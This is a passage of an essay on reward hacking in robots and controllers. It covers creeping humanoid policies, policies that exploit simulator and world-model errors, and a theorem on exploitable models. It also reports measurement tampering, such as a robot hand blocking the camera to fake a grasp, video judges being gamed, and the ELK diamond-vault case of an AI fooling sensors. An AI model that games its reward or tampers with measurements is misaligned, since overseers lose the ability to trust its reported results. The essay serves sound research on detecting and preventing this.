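which is positive for any speed between zero and *b*/4 and highest at *b*/8. However small *b* is, the best policy creeps. Bora's robot did so every time the command was to stand still.

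*Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing* (2026) lists the same formula as Bora's, with the same width, for two humanoids, the Unitree H1 and G1. Whether those robots creep depends on the rest of their rewards. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) reports nearly the opposite problem with an exponential speed reward. On stepping stones and balance beams, a legged robot that was supposed to keep walking stopped in front of the obstacle to avoid falling and never crossed.

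The second fault was in the waist. Bora removed a penalty on waist rotation because it came from the settings of another robot, one that turns at its hips. Without a waist term in the reward, any slight advantage to twisting one way would keep turning the joint as far as it could go. The waist settled at its 45-degree limit and stayed there for every step of the run. The policy's statistics still looked better than those of Bora's later, corrected policy, with a reward of 27.4 against 25.7 and a fall rate of 2.8% against 5.3%. The fall rate is the fairer comparison, because the corrected reward includes the waist and the two totals presumably come from slightly different formulas.

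The third fault appeared when the robot was learning to stand on one leg. Training increased the leg lift in stages, and a gate allowed each increase only if the tracking error, averaged over ten joints and the whole motion, was below about 14 degrees (0.25 radians). The robot kept both feet on the ground, and the hip that was supposed to lift the leg missed its target by 59 degrees, but the logged average was only about 4 degrees.

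The arithmetic explains how. A miss of 59 degrees is 1.03 radians. If one joint in ten misses by that much for 30% of the motion, it adds

1.03 × 0.3 / 10 ≈ 0.03 radians

to the average. To fail the gate by itself, the hip would have had to miss by more than 8 radians, which is more than a full turn. The gate approved all seven increases, as fast as its time limit allowed.

Finally, Bora tested how well the robot withstood sideways pushes. A push of 0.5 metres per second knocked over 88% of the simulated robots, while a push of 2.0 metres per second from the same side knocked over only 50%. The test started all the robots at the same moment and pushed them all at the same moment, so they were all at the same point in the walking cycle when pushed. The weaker push happened to catch them at a bad point. Testing more robots in the same way would have made the result more precise without correcting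 this error.

### Gaming or measurement error

The creeping meets all three tests for misalignment, because it is systematic, the robot is otherwise competent, and a better optimiser would only find the creeping speed with the highest reward more accurately. The twisted waist counts too, since further training would not push the joint back. But it is misaligned only because the designer wanted a robot that could use its waist. Somebody who cared only about falls might well have kept the policy.

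The measurement error in the push test came from the test's timing, not from anything the policy did. It would start to shape behaviour only if engineers chose between policies by their push test scores.

The leg lift is harder to classify. The gate never refused anything, so it selected nothing and, as Bora notes of such gates, carried no information about competence. Bora also argues that training optimises against a gate just as it does against a reward, because the gate selects the policy that passes. That may be true of gates in general, but it does not apply here. This case seems better described as a failure with a different cause, which the average hid. The reference motion was impossible because the robot's centre of mass in the lifted pose was 21 centimetres to the side of the supporting foot, so any robot that copied it would have fallen. Since falling carried a large penalty,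 keeping both feet down was the sensible response to a badly specified task. Seven changes to the rewards, starting positions and exploration failed to produce a lift.

So only two of these four faults are clearly gaming, and both are mild. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a clearer case in HumanoidBench, a set of simulated tasks for humanoid robots. Of 67 trained policies, nine earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reference reward, and two raters judged all nine to move unnaturally. Some flailed where they should have walked or crawled. The researchers then wrote simple scripts that hopped backwards or rocked in place, and these scored about as well. Both raters also worked on the paper, but the result with the scripts hardly depends on their judgment.

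### Ordinary bugs with known fixes

Many engineers would reply that these are ordinary bugs. Robots have always needed tuning, and somebody who sees a robot creep can correct its reward that afternoon. Bora's own results largely bear this out:

| Fault | Fix | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Creeping | A cost proportional to speed whenever the command is to stand still | Drift of 0.01 to 0.04 metres per second |
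| Waist at its limit | Command a waist angle and reward the robot for matching it | A command of 34 degrees produces 28 to 36 degrees |
| Impossible leg lift | Tilt the supporting leg by 20 degrees to bring the weight over the foot | The foot stays off the ground for the whole motion, even without a learned policy |
| Misleading push test | Push each robot at a random moment | While walking, 3%, 27%, 35% and 47% fall as pushes rise from 0.5 to 2.0 metres per second |

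The first fix works because it adds a cost that rises steeply near zero speed, where the old reward was flat. With an added cost of λ*v*, the net gain from creeping becomes *bv* − λ*v* − 4*v*², which is negative at every speed above zero as long as *b* is smaller than λ. For the gate, Bora recommends checking the largest error instead of the average and checking that the lifted foot carries no weight, but gives no before-and-after figures.

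Other teams describe similar repairs as routine. The four-legged robot in *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) kept reaching its joint limits until the designers added a large penalty for doing so. *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026) penalizes rapid switching, because heating and cooling controllers often make constant small adjustments that save very little and wear out valves and dampers.

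Designers sometimes see the problem in advance. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for the cooling valves in a hotel. Its energy formula allows a bonus for using less than a target amount, but the designers set the bonus to zero because the controller could have earned it by closing valves while guests lost their cooling. They also limited how far a valve can move in each five-minute step, using a rule that training cannot change. The controller has so far run only in "shadow mode" on 104 units, where it recommends valve settings that are not applied, so its effect on comfort and energy is still unknown.

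A more general remedy is to replace the weights in a reward with firm limits. In the Brussels house, a controller can either trade comfort against energy or treat the comfort band as a constraint. Liebeskind and colleagues found that constrained controllers broke the comfort limits less than the weighted controllers that most favored comfort, but used more energy. They behaved much like controllers with a very large weight on comfort. With constraints, the designer no longer has to pick that weight, which is useful because, according to a review that Liebeskind and colleagues cite, 79 studies of learned control used 68 different reward structures with weights chosen by trial. But constrained learning, as Laidlaw and colleagues put it, shifts the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying constraints. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) adds that for walking robots, no method yet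 guarantees that violations stay near zero, especially during learning.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tests a constraint on an agent that moves around a grid of 25 squares, four of them dirty. The agent can carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug, and the reward counts squares that do not look dirty. Trained on that reward alone, the agent covered two patches, delivered nothing to the bin, and scored 23 out of a possible 24. Osei then added a penalty for covering dirt and for ending the episode with undelivered dirt. The new agent covered nothing and delivered two of the four pieces, but it also scored 23, so the score alone did not distinguish the two agents.

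In this small world the penalty is exact, because

proxy gain = dirt delivered + penalised actions.

A strict cap on penalised actions would therefore guarantee a minimum amount of real cleaning for any given score. But Osei could write this equation only because the world contains just two ways to cheat, and both were known. Osei also had to supplement the penalty by training the agent partly on examples of cleaning without cheating. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote those examples, and performance fell back towards that of the first agent. All of the training used a single layout.

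Laidlaw and colleagues offer a remedy that does not require knowing the exploit: they subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy visits situations that the base policy rarely visits. They proved that this gives a lower bound on the improvement in the true reward. In tests that included traffic and insulin control, it did better than the usual method, which compares only the policies' actions. In the highway example, ordinary drivers seldom park on the ramp, so a policy that did so would be penalized. However, the policy has to stay fairly close to what people already do, which may rule out good ideas along with bad ones.

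The engineers' reply is mostly right about repairing the faults but less convincing about how readily they arise, since most of the fixes came after somebody noticed odd behaviour. The problem with the waist did not show up in the logged statistics.

### Compared with specifying what people want

One advantage of working with physical systems is that designers can often check the score against how the world behaves. In Bora's push test, gentle pushes knocked over more robots than hard ones. That result was immediately suspicious, and repeating the test with random timing settled the matter. In the experiments of Wen and colleagues, human approval rose although the answers hardly improved, and no check this simple revealed the problem.

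Measurements can also settle questions on which people disagree. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the two raters agreed fairly closely on whether a robot had completed its task (a correlation of 0.83), but only moderately on whether it had done so naturally (0.54). Their judgments of completion matched the benchmark well for simple tasks such as pressing a button, but poorly when success depended on speed or contact force, which are easy to measure but hard to see on video.

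These advantages apply only to quantities that somebody has thought to measure. The angle of a waist, the number of times a valve moves and the wait on a ramp are all simple to record, but each caused trouble because the reward left it out. No physical theory can list every quantity that matters, because that depends on what people want the machine for. For example, a valve wearing out early matters to whoever pays to replace it. Each new building or robot may add more quantities to track. *PIRS* (2026) cites a survey which found that reward designs for heating and cooling rarely transfer between building types or climates.

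A narrow task has fewer requirements to write down, so there is good reason to expect fewer surprises from a thermostat than from a general assistant. The requirements multiply quickly once a machine works near people. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, one policy controlling a simulated robot that scratches a patient's itch scored well on the reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. A published international specification already sets force limits, with units, for robots that touch people.

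## Policies that exploit errors in simulators and learned world models

Most learned robot controllers are trained in a simulator. Engineers often run thousands of simulated copies of a robot at once, then load the finished policy onto the real machine. Even if the reward leaves nothing out, training increases the reward that the simulator predicts. If the simulator wrongly predicts that some odd movement lifts a box, a policy rewarded for lifting the box earns the reward for that movement, so the simulator's error becomes part of the objective.

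*Model exploitation* means that a policy does well in a simulator because of the simulator's errors, and badly in reality. Physical goals seem safe partly because real objects, unlike people, can't be persuaded. During training, however, the policy interacts only with a program that imitates those objects.

Searching for the best plan makes these errors matter far more. Suppose a simulator wrongly predicts success for one failing plan in a hundred. An engineer who tries a single failing plan has a 1% chance of being misled. A search that tries 300 failing plans has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that appears to work, if the errors are independent, and will rank it above the plans that appear to fail.

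Engineers write some simulators by hand, from the equations of motion. Others are learned world models, neural networks trained on recorded data to predict what happens after an action. Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, explain why robotics needs learned models. A simulator for walking mostly has to describe the robot's own body and motors, but one for handling objects would also have to describe how gravel shifts, cans dent and T-shirts fold. A neural network can learn this from video, but it has no built-in law that stops a box from moving by itself.

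### Early cases

Simulated agents were exploiting simulator errors before deep learning. In *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (1994), Karl Sims evolved simulated animals made of jointed blocks to swim and walk. He warned that the creatures would find and exploit any bug that leaked energy into the simulation, even rounding errors, and noted that this could be used to debug a physics program. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes a similar case, in which simulated creatures sank slightly into the ground between two time steps and gained free energy from the force that pushed them back out.

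*World Models* (2018), by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, describes the same problem in a learned model. They used recordings of a game based on Doom, in which the player dodges fireballs thrown by monsters across a room, to train a neural network to predict the game. They then trained a policy entirely inside the network. The policy found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from ever throwing a fireball. When the network's predictions were nearly deterministic, the policy survived for almost all of the 2,100 steps in the simulated game. In the actual game it lasted about 190 steps, slightly less than a player who moved at random.

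Ha and Schmidhuber largely fixed this by making the network's predictions more random, so that no trick worked reliably. The policy then survived for only about 920 steps in the simulated game but about 1,090 in the real one.

### Why any ranking error is enough

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives the problem a formal definition. A *transition model* states how likely each next situation is after each action. Let *J*_T(π) be the total reward that a policy π earns on average if the world follows transition model T. Two models, T and T′, are *exploitable* if there are two available policies for which

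*J*_T(π) > *J*_T(π′) and *J*_T′(π′) > *J*_T′(π).

If T is reality and T′ is the simulator, an engineer who trusts the simulator will choose π′, the worse policy. The definition has the same form as the one for hackable rewards, with two models of the world in place of two reward functions.

The main theorem also carries over. When policies can vary smoothly, two models are exploitable unless they rank all the policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same score. The proof needs a different method because errors in a transition model compound, whereas doubling a reward function just doubles every policy's total. For example, a mistake about where the robot is at step 2 changes the model's predictions for every later step.

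The proof therefore compares the directions that raise the real and simulated scores fastest at each policy. If the two directions differ at even one policy, some small change to that policy raises one score and lowers the other, as with two different reward functions.

If the directions match throughout some small region, the two models rank all policies alike, including those outside the region. This is because a policy's score is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, and the behaviour of such a function in a small region determines its behaviour everywhere.

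As with rewards, considering only policies close to the best does not help. Nor does considering only policies that are almost deterministic.

Limiting the choice to a short, fixed list of policies is less reassuring for transition models than for rewards, because a safe but imperfect transition model is not guaranteed to exist in general. In one counterexample, a machine has two states and two buttons, and a different button is correct in each state. The list contains a policy that always presses the correct button, one that never does, and one that is right in only one of the states. Every possible model of the machine ranks these policies in the same order, so no safe model can rank them differently.

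This counterexample is harmless, since no model of that machine could mislead anyone about the three policies. It refutes the general guarantee but does not show that short lists are dangerous. It is still unknown whether there is a simple condition under which a fixed list allows an imperfect but safe model.

### How far ahead a model stays reliable

Many reversals are too small to matter, so the paper introduces a tolerance, ε, and counts a pair of policies only if the two models rank them in opposite orders, each by a margin of more than ε. It then examines how far ahead a policy can plan before a reversal of that size becomes possible.

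The answer depends on the planning horizon and on the model's error. Controllers usually count later rewards for less. If each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, all future steps together weigh as much as ten full steps, so the horizon is 10. The error, δ, is the largest gap between the probabilities that the model and reality assign to any outcome of any action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, no reversal larger than ε can occur up to a horizon of

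*H* = ((1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)) / 2.

Suppose the designer tolerates a reversal worth one step of full reward, so ε = 1. With an error of 1% (δ = 0.01), the square root is 20 and the safe horizon is 11 steps. With an error of 0.01% (δ = 0.0001), the square root is 200 and the horizon is 101 steps. Making the model a hundred times as accurate therefore extends the safe horizon only about ninefold.

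A simple example shows that the bound cannot be improved. A robot earns one point for every step it remains standing and has two ways to shift its weight. One is safe, and the other carries a 1% chance per step of a fall from which the robot never gets up. The model swaps the two, so the robot chooses the risky one. At a horizon of 11 steps, the safe way earns 11 points and the risky way 10, so the error loses one point. At a horizon of 101 steps, the safe way earns 101 points and the risky way about 50, so the same error loses about half the reward.

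The ninefold figure depends on keeping the tolerance at one point however long the plan is. If a designer instead accepts reversals of up to 10% of the largest possible total, the same mathematics gives a safe horizon of 1 + 1/(9δ) steps. This is about 12 steps at an error of 1% and about 1,112 at 0.01%, so the more accurate model extends the horizon about ninetyfold.

The result assumes a finite number of situations and actions, whereas joint angles vary continuously. The error measure also doesn't account for how close a wrong prediction is to the truth. If a ball always lands in one spot and the model always predicts a spot a millimetre away, δ has its maximum value of 1, the same as if the model had predicted the next room. The guaranteed horizon is then only 1 + ε steps.

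As with hackable rewards, training may never find a reversed pair. According to the paper, small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter much for safety. Experiments are needed to measure how often policies exploit their models and how much damage this does.

### A box that jumps into the hand

Amigo and colleagues taught a Unitree G1 humanoid to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it off a table. They trained a world model on 16.5 hours of unstructured activity on the real robot. The model predicts the next camera image from recent images and the robot's next command, at ten images per second. A separate part of the network gives a reward when a predicted image looks like part of a demonstration of the task. They trained the policy only inside this model.

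It soon found ways to exploit errors in the network's predictions. In one, the hand moved into the pose for lifting the box, and the box teleported into its grip. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and the box moved towards it as if pulled by an "invisible force". The network had presumably been trained on few recordings in which a hand was in the lifting pose without a box.

This behaviour meets the three tests for misalignment, at least inside the model: it is systematic, it is skilful, and more training in the same model would only make the policy better at it. But on the real robot, the hand would probably take up its pose and the box would stay on the table. That failure does little harm and is easy to see, whereas the controller that warms its own thermometer still produces a reading that looks right.

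Amigo and colleagues used the cheating policies to find errors in the model. They ran each policy on the real robot, recorded the results, and trained the model further on all the data collected so far. Seven rounds of this added 4.4 hours of recordings, with between 0.2 and 1 hour per round. People also explored the model through a virtual reality headset and collected more data wherever its predictions looked wrong. In the examples the team published, the updated model no longer showed the box moving by itself.

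The final policy lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts:

| Method | Successes in 10 attempts on the real humanoid |
|---|---|
| The team's method, in the patched model | 8 |
| Imitation of human demonstrations | 7 |
| PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, in the same patched model | 1 |
| The team's method, with a smaller and less accurate model making the predictions | 0 |

The gap between 8 and 7 is too small to mean much. The comparison also does not include a policy trained in the large model before it was patched, so it does not show how many of the eight successes were due to patching. PPO's result shows that a patched model is not enough by itself, but PPO also learned more slowly inside the model, so exploitation may not be why it failed.

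The smaller model also failed every attempt at two other tasks: pushing a T-shaped block into position and having a four-legged robot push a cube into a football goal. Its predictions of the same future varied little compared with how wrong they were, which the researchers call "confidently wrong". This fits what Ha and Schmidhuber found, since a policy can rely on an error only if it occurs every time.

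The cube task also produced a case of ordinary specification gaming. Images that resembled a demonstration earned 1 point, and images of the cube in the goal earned 10. With short practice episodes, PPO learned to approach the cube and back away repeatedly, collecting single points. A more accurate world model would not have prevented this, because the flaw was in the reward.

### Exploiting policies that still work

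Exploitation during training does not always ruin a policy. In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) let a robot arm play with objects on its own for up to eight hours at a time. A vision-language model suggested tasks based on a view of the table. A *vision-language-action model*, which is a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements, attempted them. The researchers trained a world model on 30 hours of this play and compared it with models trained on six hours of data collected by human operators.

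The play included many slips, collisions and missed grasps, while human demonstrations mostly showed success. The other models' most common error was to predict a success that had not happened. Yin and colleagues then used reinforcement learning inside the world models to further train policies that had learned from ten or fewer demonstrations. In the play-trained model, this raised success on the real robot by up to 65%. In the demonstration-trained model, the gains were smaller and training became unstable. The policy exploited failures that the model did not predict, and real success fell.

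In the paper's appendix, however, Yin and colleagues report that policies often still worked well on the real robot after partly collapsing, in several runs with the weaker models, into movements that made no sense in reality but earned high rewards in the model. They suggest that the policy learns useful things from the model along with false ones, and that many of the false ones concern situations that never arise in reality. For example, a policy may have learned to exploit a carrot that floats, but the carrot never floats on a real table, so that part of the policy is never used.

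This is counter-evidence, but it is hard to weigh because the researchers do not say how many policies "often" refers to, and their training method limited what a policy could do wrong. They froze the original policy and trained only a small network to steer it, so every movement still came from a policy that had learned from human demonstrations. Laidlaw and colleagues propose a similar remedy, which penalises a policy for straying from what people ordinarily do. A policy trained from scratch, like the one on the humanoid, has no such constraint.

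Yin and colleagues also saw the opposite effect when training went on for too long. Policies learned to exploit the model's errors, so they succeeded more often in the model but less often on the robot. The researchers suggest testing policies on the real robot during training and stopping when the results get worse.

The researchers also used the play-trained model to predict the success rates of 18 policies, and its predictions correlated strongly with results on the real robot (0.88). Those policies had learned from human demonstrations, so they had no chance to learn to exploit the model's errors. An engineer could reasonably use such a model to compare policies like these and still find it unreliable for judging a policy trained inside it.

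### Measuring the drift

The gap between simulated and actual success can grow as a policy improves, because a better policy reaches situations that the model's training data did not cover. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tracked this gap in *WoVR* using LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. LIBERO's own physics simulator stood in for the real world, which made frequent checks practical. Success inside the learned model kept rising while success in LIBERO lagged behind. The researchers then trained the model further on recordings of the improved policy, and the gap narrowed.

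They also tested whether the source of the recordings mattered or only their number:

| Recordings used to train the world model | Average success on two groups of tasks |
|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 50.0% |
| 1,500 of the starting policy | 75.8% |
| 2,500 of the starting policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 of the starting policy and 1,000 of the improved policy | 82.5% |

With the total held at 2,500 recordings, adding recordings of the improved policy raised success by five percentage points more than adding recordings of the old one. But even without updates, the model had already raised success by more than 25 points. Its errors misled the policy somewhat but did not come close to cancelling the benefit.

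Jiang and colleagues also shortened the predictions by starting some practice episodes just before the point where the policy tended to fail, such as shortly before a grasp, rather than at the beginning of the task. This gave the model fewer steps in which to drift away from reality. Without this change, the average fell from 82.5% to 79.7%.

The benefits carried over to real robots. On three tasks per arm, with 30 attempts per task, average success rose from 51.1% to 80.0% on a precise arm and from 15.5% to 28.9% on a less precise one. Researchers accept an imperfect model because real practice is scarce. Across all four groups of LIBERO tasks, reinforcement learning directly on 2,500 episodes per group raised success from 40.5% to only 44.6%. Jiang and colleagues reached 69.5% by using the same number of episodes for a world model.

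Another approach is to reward the policy less when the model's predictions look unreliable. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, trained a separate network to give each short piece of predicted video an unreliability score, *h*, between 0 and 1. The policy's reward then becomes

adjusted reward = (1 − α*h*) × original reward,

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Average success on three groups of LIBERO tasks rose from 48.7% to 63.7%, compared with 60.9% for a version of Jiang and colleagues' method that never updated the world model. On a real G1 robot, which had to put a tissue in a box and headphones on a stand, successes rose from 27 to 32 out of 40. That is encouraging, but a difference of five could easily be chance.

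The best value of α varied from task to task. The unreliability score is also a proxy, since the network learned it from measures of image quality, visual similarity, depth and motion. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a good score does not guarantee correct physics. With enough training, a policy might learn to exploit errors that the score doesn't reflect.

### Models that predict success for failing actions

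In robotics, world models often err by predicting success. This is more dangerous than erring equally in both directions, because a policy searches for actions that the model predicts will succeed. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) found in *World-VLA-Loop* that video models handle near misses especially badly. When a gripper is slightly out of place and fails to grasp an object, the model often shows it succeeding.

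Liu and colleagues responded by training a model on near misses as well as successes and having it predict the reward together with the video. Across eight tasks, the model's predicted video then ended in the correct outcome 88.5% of the time. They next alternated between improving the policy in the model and updating the model with the new policy's attempts. After two rounds, success rates on two real-world tasks had risen by 36.7 and 26.6 percentage points.

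*World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) measured how poorly some released models distinguish success from failure. One of them scores, from 0 to 1, how well a sequence of actions is likely to turn out. On a group of LIBERO tasks, it gave 484 failing sequences an average score of 0.601 and their successful counterparts an average of 0.603. The researchers also tested a video model on a real robot arm after further training on successful demonstrations. By an automatic comparison of images, its predictions for 65 of 71 actual failures looked more like success than failure.

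The likely cause is in the training data. Suppose that in every recording, the robot grips the cup firmly once its hand is around the cup, and the cup then rises. A network can predict the rise perfectly from the hand's position, without using grip strength. The training loss does not penalize this, because the data contain no weak grips from the same position. Xu and colleagues prove this for a simplified case. They do not claim that every network takes this shortcut, since a network may learn about weak grips from other situations.

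To fix this, they supply the missing comparisons. They take a successful demonstration, keep its beginning, and alter the later actions, for example by loosening the grip or letting go too early. They run the altered version on the robot and train the model on whatever happens. In tests with demonstrations kept out of training, failures that looked like successes fell from 27 of 30 to 10 of 30.

Three people who had not worked on the study also judged half of these cases without knowing which model had made each prediction. By majority vote, 8 of 15 failures looked like successes before the repair and none did afterwards. For the same predictions, the automatic comparison gave 13 before and 6 after. It seems to have exaggerated the problem, but both methods showed an improvement.

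Improving the model's predictions did not improve control. The model tested on LIBERO also chooses the robot's actions, and after the repair it completed 96.55% of tasks, compared with 96.80% after the same amount of ordinary further training. In a kitchen simulator, one version of the repair improved the predictions, but the robot succeeded at opening a drawer only 17 times out of 30, down from 28. Xu and colleagues also warn that a model can appear less optimistic just by predicting more failures of every kind. On the LIBERO tasks where their method helped most, the model wrongly marked 38% of successful actions as failures, up from 31%.

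### Compared with a learned model of approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback and training a robot in a learned world model both optimize a policy to score highly according to a neural network that is only an approximation. The central theorem of *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies to both, because it covers any two ways of scoring policies, whether they differ in the reward or in the physics. The paper also shows that every case of model exploitation can be rewritten as a case of reward hacking. Modeling a physical system instead of people therefore gives no protection against this kind of failure during training.

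Developers can correct a model of a physical system by recording what the real system does. When the humanoid's policy relied on a box that moved by itself, the researchers ran the policy with a real box and recorded what happened. After training on a few hours of such recordings, the model no longer made the error in the published examples. To correct a model of approval, however, developers have to ask people again, and those people may make the same mistakes as before. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, new ratings from the same evaluators would have trained the reward model to score many wrong answers as good. Wen and colleagues could see the problem because they already knew which answers were correct.

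People also change in response to the systems that model them. Economists call a version of this the Lucas critique: a policy based on a model of the economy can fail because people adapt to the policy. A box slides the same way after a robot learns to push it, so a correction to a model of the box stays correct.

People can correct a model against reality only where they run the policy and check the result. A laboratory can let a robot reach for a box that doesn't move, but a power grid operator can hardly test a policy on the grid if it is known to exploit the simulator. The laboratory also needs a camera that shows where the box really is.

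## Sensors that report success without success

Thermometers, cameras and electricity meters are physical objects with their own faults. In an electronic thermometer, temperature changes the resistance of a component, a circuit turns the resistance into a voltage, a chip turns the voltage into a number, and a cable carries the number to the controller. Anything that disturbs one of these steps changes the reading, even if the temperature stays the same. The controller receives only the number, and its reward usually depends on that number too.

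### Four causes of a false reading

Suppose the controller in the unstaffed vaccine store has to keep the stock at 5 degrees. The display shows 5, but the vaccines are at 12. This could have happened in four different ways.

A faulty thermometer whose readings scatter at random causes ordinary error, but one that always reads seven degrees too low makes the controller misaligned.

In *sensor spoofing*, an outsider feeds the controller false readings. The controller then behaves much as it would with a broken thermometer, but it makes more sense to call this a security failure than misalignment, because the designers gave the controller a target that worked and an attacker replaced it.

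The controller may have learned by trial and error to blow cold air on the thermometer for a few seconds, much as the house controller could learn to warm its own thermometer. This is misalignment, even though the controller doesn't need a concept of a thermometer to do it.

Finally, a more capable system might predict both the reading and the temperature of the vaccines, and choose the burst of cold air because the reading will look right. This is also misalignment, and it is the only case that clearly fits Shah and colleagues' narrower definition, which requires the system to know that it is acting against its developers' intent.

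The accidental and the deliberate burst of cold air are both *measurement tampering*, in which an AI system makes its sensors report a good outcome without bringing it about. The deliberate burst may be harder to catch. A trick learned by accident in training works on the sensors that were there at the time, so a second thermometer in the middle of the store would probably expose it, but a system that plans could take that thermometer into account.

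### The robot hand

The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which describes a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback. A person repeatedly watches two short video clips of a system's behaviour and picks the one closer to the goal. About 900 choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. Another robot, which was supposed to grasp objects, instead learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it.

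This case is hard to assign to either side of the comparison between physical systems and people. The goal was physical, but the reward was a model of human judges' approval, so the case could count as evidence that systems learn to fool people. However, the judges saw a flat image with little information about depth, and a computer program could have made the same mistake from the same image. OpenAI fixed the problem by improving the measurement, without changing the judges. It added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to see. A touch sensor in the fingers would presumably have worked as well.

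### Programs that judge from video

Engineers increasingly use programs to judge whether a robot has succeeded. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested Robometer, a model that looks at eight frames of video and estimates the probability that a robot has done what its instruction asked. They used this probability as the reward for training a robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, in a simulator that recorded which drawers actually moved. Over five training runs, success rose from 17.2% to 27.4%. But failed attempts in which the robot opened the upper drawer also rose, from 14.1% to 25.0% of all attempts. When the researchers used the simulator's record as the reward instead, success rose by 13.9 percentage points and these failures hardly changed.

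The same thing happened when they ran the policies on a real robot arm, with 120 attempts for each trained reward and for the starting policy:

| Reward used in training | Opened the middle drawer | Failed and opened the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| The simulator's record | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The camera worked throughout, and a person watching the video could have seen which drawer was open, but the model misinterpreted the images. It gave successful attempts an average score of 0.64 and attempts that opened the wrong drawer an average of 0.61. The average over all attempts was 0.32, because most achieved very little.

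Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula. If training rewards high scores but penalises straying from the starting policy, then in the ideal case

new share of an outcome ∝ old share × exp(*k* × score),

where *k* grows with the strength of training. Suppose for simplicity that every attempt gets the average score of its group, which works out at about 0.18 for the remaining failures, and that *k* is 2. Success then rises from 17% to 30%, and wrong-drawer failures rise from 14% to 23%. Both grow at the expense of attempts that achieved little. The model does not have to prefer the wrong drawer to the right one. It only has to score the wrong drawer above the average attempt.

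Two common checks missed the problem. The first was whether success rose during training, and it did. The second was whether the reward model could distinguish success from failure. It scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time. The overall figure hid this weakness, as the average did in Bora's leg-lift test.

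Luo and colleagues suggest a better check: scoring a few hundred attempts by the untrained policy and seeing whether any recognisable kind of failure scores higher than the attempts it competes with. The check predicted the result correctly in all nine of their studies, including seven in which they made the prediction before training. In one study, a robot had to stack a red cube while a similar cube was nearby, and training raised the rate of stacking the wrong cube from 20% to 69%, as predicted.

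To repair this, they put every object that the instruction did not name back in its starting position after each attempt, rendered the images again, and scored those. Opening the wrong drawer then earned no reward. On the real robot, policies trained this way failed by opening the wrong drawer in 10.8% of attempts. But the repair needs a simulator, where engineers can move objects back at will.

General-purpose models have also been poor judges. Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, trained robots on 40 tasks, starting from random movements, with a model's judgement of the video as the only reward. Robots reached 50% success on seven tasks with GPT-5 as the judge and on five with Gemini 3 Pro. The policies often looked successful to the judge but were not. All the judges sometimes missed brief events, misread objects that were partly out of view, or gave credit because an object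 was near its goal. In an example from *RoboReward* (2026), another Google model gave full marks to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it was supposed to put it.

These were leading models of 2025, and newer ones may well do better. Schroeder and colleagues' purpose-built judge reached 50% success on 24 tasks, and it failed more often by giving too little reward than by rewarding false success. Removing realistic failed attempts from its training data made reward hacking more common. So better training can reduce the problem considerably, at least for errors visible on video.

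### The diamond in the vault

Some false readings would fool even a perfect judge of video. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate this with a thought experiment about an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. The vault is full of sensors and moving parts that no person fully understands. The system works in three steps:

1. A predictor takes the camera images so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show.
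2. A second model, which has learned from human judgements, rates how good the predicted video looks.
3. A search tries many sequences of actions and carries out the one with the best rating.

One sequence of actions might trap a thief, while another might let the thief leave with the diamond as the camera shows a picture of it. If both produce the same video, people will rate them the same, however carefully they judge it. Whether the diamond is in the room is a physical fact, so human values are not in dispute here.

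Christiano and colleagues think installing more cameras, perhaps watching each other, is sensible, but they do not want to rely on it. It may stop working against a sufficiently capable system, and they consider it dangerous if people have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI. An extra camera gives the search one more condition to meet, and a sequence can meet it either by keeping the diamond safe or by fooling all of the cameras.

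Developers would rather get the information from the predictor. To predict that a camera will show a picture of a diamond, the predictor must somehow represent that the picture will appear. They could add a part called a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They could train the reporter on easy cases, where people are sure of the answer.

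Two reporters would do equally well on those cases: a *direct translator*, which reports the predictor's best estimate of where the diamond is, and a *human simulator*, which reports what a person would believe after watching the video. The two differ only when people would be fooled, and the training data contains no reliable answers for such cases. If people mislabel even a few examples, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

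A system with no information about people could not learn to be a human simulator. But if engineers replaced the human labels with an automatic rule, such as "the diamond is there if all three sensors agree", the reporter could learn to predict the rule's output. It would then be just as wrong as a human simulator when the sensors were wrong.

According to the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the problem was unsolved in the worst case. For every training method its researchers had thought of, they could describe a situation where a model would give clearly wrong answers despite having the information to answer correctly. They said such situations might or might not arise in practice.

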